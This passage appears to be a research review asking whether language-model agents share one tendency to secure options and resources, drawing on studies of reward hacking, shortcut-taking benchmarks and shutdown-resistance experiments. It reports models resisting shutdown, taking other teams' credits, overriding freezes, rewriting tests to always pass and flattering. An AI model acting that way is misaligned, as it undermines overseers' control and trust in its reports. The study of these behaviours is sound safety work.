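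Giordani also reports that insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose produce gradients that are often at right angles or opposed. This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding that the two have nearly the same effect, probably because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. If that was the mean over both datasets, the subtraction removed their shared component, and the remainders would tend to point in opposite directions regardless of the data. The result would then show that the model distinguishes the two purposes, but not that the two datasets train it in opposite ways.

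Both accounts matter for precautions. If Nadaf's account is right, a shared mode for securing things could depend more on a direction the model already had than on what the agent's tasks have in common. If Giordani's is right, an agent might begin to take more than it needs because further training weakened an earlier restraint, even though no task rewarded it for doing so.

### From one kind of cheating to another

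Reward hacking is closer to the behavior of agents than bad advice is, because a model learns it from reward. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores their answers. Some flaws rewarded flattery, and others rewarded code that games its tests. Training on code gaming alone raised the flattery rate from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on flattery alone raised the code-gaming rate from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

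The transfer is large but partial. Ordinary reinforcement learning on flattery raised the flattery rate to 72.4 percent, and training on code gaming produced about three fifths of that increase. Training on flattery raised code gaming about two fifths as much as training on code gaming did. Beigi and colleagues also trained a detector to recognize cheating from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained on flattery was fairly good at recognizing needlessly padded answers, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code gaming was not much better than chance. Code gaming thus has its own cluster in the reward model's activity, but the model doing the cheating may not represent it separately. The transfer in behavior suggests that this model represents code gaming and flattery at least partly together.

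Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences, none about programming, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They used 60 of these pairs to calculate a "shortcut" direction in the internal activity of two small language models. They then trained the models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that scored their work. Both models learned to replace the tests with code that always passes, and their activity moved along the shortcut direction as they did. A randomly chosen cheating attempt scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen honest one 97 percent of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style distinguished cheating from honest attempts little better than chance.

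Training barely changed the direction: when Wu and Tang recalculated it from the trained models, its cosine with the original was at least 0.99. Reinforcement learning had apparently increased the models' use of an existing representation of shortcuts rather than creating a new one for tampering with tests. Activity along the direction could still accompany the cheating without causing it, but Wu and Tang found that lowering the reward for attempts with high shortcut scores suppressed the cheating.

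Models that learn to cheat don't always become broadly misaligned. In 2026, experimenters trained two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that had many kinds of loophole. Both models then cheated more often in unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of sabotage, deception and other serious misbehavior stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. The same models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples. The cheating also spread unevenly. The models did well when a familiar trick worked but often gave up after one attempt when it didn't, which looks more like a set of separate strategies than a single drive to cheat.

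One of the unfamiliar tasks involved something close to securing resources, because a model could take more processors than it was allowed. The model cheated more in this task as training went on, but mostly by calculating answers before the timer started rather than by taking processors.

Good behavior can spread between tasks as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, concern for human welfare and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks than a model given the same amount of training without this material. With only health examples added, the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking in other fields, and with no health or science examples among those added, it still improved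 on tests of health advice.

In these results, the effects of training carry over widely, but not necessarily along one direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained several traits at once and report changes in behavior, not in the model's internal activity. Their results are also consistent with several moderately broad habits, each helping on many benchmarks. Openness to correction is the trait closest to accepting shutdown, and training on it could work against a tendency to preserve options if the two share a representation.

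Wu and Tang's method could help test whether an agent's different precautions share a direction. Researchers could write pairs of everyday sentences that differ only in whether someone keeps a reserve or leaves a way back, and calculate a direction from them. They could then check whether the agent's internal activity moves along that direction when it copies a file, asks for a larger budget or keeps a login session open. Training a separate copy of the agent on each precaution would show whether rewarding one makes the others more common. The experiment would also need a control copy trained on equally varied work without precautions, because Nadaf's harmless mixture moved the model almost as far as the harmful mixture did.

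## Do language model agents show one general tendency to secure options and resources?

If a language model had one dominant internal mode for securing options and resources, then a model that secures them in one task should also do so in others. Across models, the rates of this behavior in different tasks should be positively correlated. Several recent studies have run many models through the same tasks, so we can begin to check both predictions.

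### What a single tendency predicts

The results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each task, where each entry records how often the model secured something it shouldn't have. If a single tendency explained the table, each entry would equal the strength of the tendency in that model multiplied by how strongly that task brings it out. A table like this has only one mode, and mathematicians call it rank one.

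Row and column totals can't show whether a table is rank one. In this invented example, two models each attempt two tasks 100 times:

| | One tendency, task 1 | One tendency, task 2 | Separate habits, task 1 | Separate habits, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 48 | 2 |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

In both versions, model A misbehaves 50 times and model B 10 times, with 48 of these cases in task 1 and 12 in task 2. Model A is five times as likely as model B to misbehave in either task if both models share one tendency. If they have separate habits, model A misbehaves almost entirely in task 1 and model B almost entirely in task 2.

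If there is a single tendency, each entry in the table should be close to the model's total times the task's total, divided by the total for the whole table. For model A in task 1 this gives 50 × 48 / 60 = 40, which matches the one-tendency version exactly. In the version with separate habits, every entry differs from its predicted value by 8. Differences larger than chance would produce are evidence against a single tendency. The share of the table that the strongest mode explains is less informative. Even with separate habits, that mode explains 96 percent of the sum of squared entries, because one large entry outweighs the rest.

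### Seven tasks with a tempting shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to filling in such a table. Ten models worked as agents in a simulated computer system with policy documents, logs and tools. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned.

| Task | Shortcut | Kind of action | Among the three tasks with most cases? |
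|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a shortfall in a team's cloud budget | Take credits from another team | Resource-securing | Yes |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use a higher-priority account assigned to someone else | Resource-securing | No |
| Submit an analysis before the virtual machine closes | Tamper with the shutdown or forge the submission | Partly option-preserving | Yes |
| Save a training run before a cost-control shutdown | Disable the shutdown | Option-preserving | No |
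| Answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Hide notes for future sessions | Option-preserving | No |
| Roll out software during maintenance | Override the maintenance freeze | Neither | Yes |
| Validate an audit report | Move tokens into a restricted reserve | Neither | No |

Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Automatic checks tested for the shortcut by inspecting the state of the system, not the agent's description of its work. After two manual corrections, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues counted 86 runs with the shortcut, or 5.1 percent. The table below breaks these down by version, with some counts calculated from the reported differences.

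| Version | Cases in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Agent told it is being monitored | 6 |
| Policy on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Stakes described as critical | 4 |
| Stakes critical and existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 points, to one run in 210. Agents that grabbed resources indiscriminately should have kept taking the shortcut, so the behavior depends at least partly on whether it helps.

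Critical stakes made no difference, as we would expect if training standardizes rewards. But with only four cases in each version, an increase of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The argument from repeated reinforcement implies that an agent will secure things early, before it knows whether it will need them. A review of the 86 cases, done mostly by other language models, confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved method first, so these agents mostly broke the rules after that method had failed or stalled.

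However, the benchmark would not have detected an early, harmless precaution. Asking for an extension and exporting a copy of the weights are part of the official procedure in some tasks, so an agent that did both at every opportunity would score zero. The 5.1 percent therefore mainly measures how willing agents are to cross a boundary to get something. It would not include Turner's example of an agent that books a little more computing time than it needs.

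### Concentration by task and by model

Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases (84.9 percent), but no purpose sets these three apart from the other four. Agents often took another team's credits but did not often use a better account, though both secure resources. They often tampered with the closure of a virtual machine but did not often disable a cost-control shutdown, though both keep something running. This pattern favors local habits or incentives over a general tendency. In the budget task, for instance, the agent has a transfer tool and can remove the remaining shortfall with one command.

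Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the cases, or 66.3 percent, taking the shortcut in 17.3 and 16.7 percent of their runs respectively. No other model exceeded 6.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In the budget task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both cut spending and asked for an extension but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, writing that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The models seem to differ in general disposition.

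The two patterns are compatible, since a rank-one table can be concentrated in a few rows and a few columns at once. The question is whether Gemini's lead holds across tasks, and in proportion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report a lead in all seven tasks. Their leave-one-task-out results imply that it ranges from about 43 percentage points in one task to less than 2 in another. A lead of 2 points is about one run in 48, so the tasks with small leads provide very little evidence of agreement. Some agreement is also expected because the comparison selects the two models with the highest totals.

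I give this disposition less weight because it was easy to shift. In a follow-up on the three busiest tasks with the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did each of two other measures. With the reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro never took the shortcut, but Gemini 3 Flash still did in 4 of 9 runs. Of the 12 cases that remained across the three measures, nine were in the budget task and none were in the virtual machine task. This unevenness fits several task-specific temptations better than one general tendency that was weakened, though each task had only six runs per measure.

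### Why low rates limit the test

The four tasks with the fewest cases together had 13 in 960 runs. If a single tendency explained the table, the Gemini models should account for eight or nine of those cases and the other eight models combined for four or five. Four or five cases are far too few to show whether a model that sometimes takes credits also sometimes borrows an account.

Each combination of model and task had only 24 runs, so a model with no cases on a task could still have a true rate of nearly 12 percent on it. The runs were split across eight versions, and the version that produced 43 percent of all cases contributed only three runs to each combination.

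A better test would focus on the blocked version and run it perhaps 200 times for each model and task. A model with a true rate of 5 percent would produce about ten cases per task. Researchers could fit the rank-one table and compare the residuals with what chance would produce. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost around $300, so the 14,000 runs needed here might cost about $2,500.

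Earlier work doesn't fill the gap. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, tests whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, meaning goals useful for reaching others. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues consider its tests narrow and say they mix what models can do with what they tend to do. A high score could therefore reflect skill at pursuing such goals when a scenario is set up to elicit them.

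Hopman and colleagues (2026) used more realistic scenarios that covered self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting a goal from change. They rarely found scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal of its own, but short additions to the prompt that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative had a large effect. This sensitivity offers another way to test whether the three behaviors have a common cause inside the model. A common cause would be likely if one added sentence raised all three in proportion, because unrelated habits should respond unevenly.

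### Differences between models and modes inside them

Even a perfect rank-one table would only describe how models differ from one another, so it would not show that the behaviors share a mechanism. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Models can likewise differ along a single dimension because some developers train more carefully than others or because some models are more capable. Conversely, if every model had an equally strong mode for securing resources, the models would hardly differ, and a comparison between them would miss it.

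In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) ran a similar test on a broader range of behaviors. They gave 24 models 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, and a language model scored each response from 1 to 5. One component explained 60.2 percent of the variation between models, nearly eight times as much as the next. Models that scored well on one behavior usually scored well on others.

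But the two behaviors closest to our question don't vary together. Power-seeking scores had a correlation of 0.737 with the general component, while self-preservation scores had one of −0.113. The component therefore accounts for about 54 percent of the variation between models in power-seeking and about 1 percent in self-preservation. If it were the only link between the two behaviors, their correlation would be about −0.08.

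The negative sign is hard to interpret. High scores stand for good behavior, and in one self-preservation scenario a model earns the top score by supporting a switch that could terminate it. A negative sign would then mean that generally well-behaved models are slightly more inclined to preserve themselves, but Petrova and Burden take it to mean that these models show less self-preservation. With only 24 models, a value this close to zero could easily be chance, so I read it as no clear relationship. The scenarios may also have been too easy to reveal differences between the models, since scores varied least in the category that includes self-preservation.

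Capability and training could each help explain the general component. It correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across the 19 models that had a score, and Petrova and Burden note that developers may apply similar training to many behaviors at once.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored self-preservation and power-seeking separately in 13 models. The self-preservation measures were how often a model refused a mission that endangered its continuity, and how often a threat to its survival reversed a choice it had made consistently. The power-seeking measures were how often a model chose power when no task required it, and how readily its plans for a task included accumulating resources.

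Scores for self-preservation and power-seeking were both intermediate on average and varied considerably between models. Huang and colleagues report no correlation between the two, so their study doesn't establish that they rise and fall together. Qwen3.5-27B showed self-preservation without much power-seeking, scoring above 0.3 for the first and below 0.3 for the second on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also compared three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. Because this comparison is within each model, it bears more directly on the question of a shared mode. Reasoning raised the average of five motive scores by 18 to 33 percent. The five motives include curiosity, flattery and a preference for AI over humans, and the preference for AI stood out most. If all five scores rose, the cause could be something shared, but it could also be better reasoning about each scenario separately.

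### Shutdown resistance and unclear instructions

The most striking rates come from shutdown experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The researchers gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97 percent of the time, even when told not to. Others did so far less, and small changes to the prompt had a large effect on the rates. For example, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was moved into the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules.

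Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), which was that the model had been told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. Rajamanoharan and Nanda measured how often Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown, and counted anything else as a failure, even looking at the files.

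| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. When Gemini didn't comply after an advance warning, its written reasoning included a claim that it had to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 percent of those cases, the reasoning also included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

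Ambiguous instructions don't explain all of the resistance to shutdown. Palisade's post *shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes increasingly firm prompts, the last of which put shutdown above "literally any other instruction". Firmer wording reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and found them less effective than the prompts it had written, which it took as further evidence of how much wording matters. The models could still have a weak preference for staying on, but the math test is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

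### A rank-one fit for shutdown

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown in more varied settings by inserting shutdown requests into records of agents at work. It also addressed one source of ambiguity by giving each agent a tool to check whether a request came from its authorized operator. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for 63,000 tests.

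Each model had 3,000 tests in each setting, enough for a rough rank-one fit. The table shows the percentage of requests each model did not obey, followed in parentheses by the percentage a single tendency would predict from the row and column totals.

| Model | Fixing software bugs | Terminal tasks | Recorded developer sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 (2.5) | 11.7 (11.8) | 6.1 (4.4) |
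| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 (1.9) | 8.5 (8.7) | 1.7 (3.2) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 (0.8) | 3.9 (3.8) | 1.8 (1.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 (0.2) | 1.1 (1.1) | 0.0 (0.4) |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.1) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.3 (0.2) | 0.0 (0.1) |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The fit is good enough to show a common factor. Three models account for most of the resistance, and the terminal tasks produce the most. But the common factor leaves sizable variation unexplained. DeepSeek disobeyed four times as often as Qwen when fixing bugs, but less than a third as often in the developer sessions. A single tendency can't produce that reversal. With this many tests, chance is unlikely to explain it either, although tests built from the same task are not independent. These settings all involve computer work and one kind of request, so a shared mode should be easy to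 find here.

The common factor may also have little to do with preserving options. When Biyani and colleagues removed the tool for checking requests, Fable 5's rate on terminal tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5 percent. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. Whether a model seems to resist shutdown or comply with it therefore depends partly on how much it trusts unexpected messages. In the terminal tasks with the checking tool, suspicion was the most common reason agents gave for carrying on, at 38.6 percent of cases.

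Suspicion doesn't explain all of the disobedience. In the developer sessions, 60.8 percent of disobedient responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its completed fix had not been submitted.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only model tested in both this study and *Instrumental Choices*. It had nearly the highest rate of shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, yet it obeyed about 99 percent or more of the genuine shutdown requests in this study. One strong tendency to secure options and resources should have raised both its rate of shortcuts and its rate of resisting shutdown. The comparison is imperfect, because tampering with a shutdown script to finish a job differs from refusing an operator who says stop, but it still shows that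 a model can cross boundaries for resources and accept its own shutdown.

### Planning without a habit

An agent might take all of these actions by planning, without any learned habit. If it has to submit answers and a shutdown would prevent that, it can work out from the situation that delaying the shutdown would help.

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one participant distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a "general" kind, in which reinforcement learning has left the model inclined to preserve itself whenever it can. This participant held that the narrow kind fully explains the math experiment. Another thought the distinction mattered much less, because a model that works out in each task that staying on is useful will behave much like one with a built-in drive, and more capable models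 will work this out more often. The reply was that a prompt that sets a goal can also limit it, for example by stating that shutdown always comes first, but such an instruction might not restrain a drive that transfers across contexts.

The distinction is essential to the theory of modes because planning can make rates rise and fall together across tasks. A model that is better at finding routes around obstacles, or less likely to follow rules, will take more shortcuts in every task. That would look like a strong common factor even if training had never reinforced securing options or resources. Planning may itself depend on something shared inside the network, such as a signal that marks obstacles to finishing a task. The relevant mode would then be task completion, and securing options and resources would be one of its consequences.

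An agent that secures options and resources out of habit should sometimes do so even when it's pointless, such as by taking extra credits it can't use or delaying a shutdown after its work is done, while an agent that plans has no reason to. So far the evidence fits planning better, or at least a habit tied closely to need. Agents took the permitted but useless shortcut once in 210 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always shut down when asked to after finishing their work.

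Those opportunities were conspicuous, though, and a trained agent may have learned not to take such opportunities. Permitted precautions that take little effort would be a fairer test of the habit Turner describes. Experimenters could offer an agent spare computing time, extra copies and longer sessions in tasks that clearly need none of them, and count how often it accepts. If one model accepted all three and another refused all three, the experimenters could train the first to decline one kind of offer and see whether it also stopped accepting the others.
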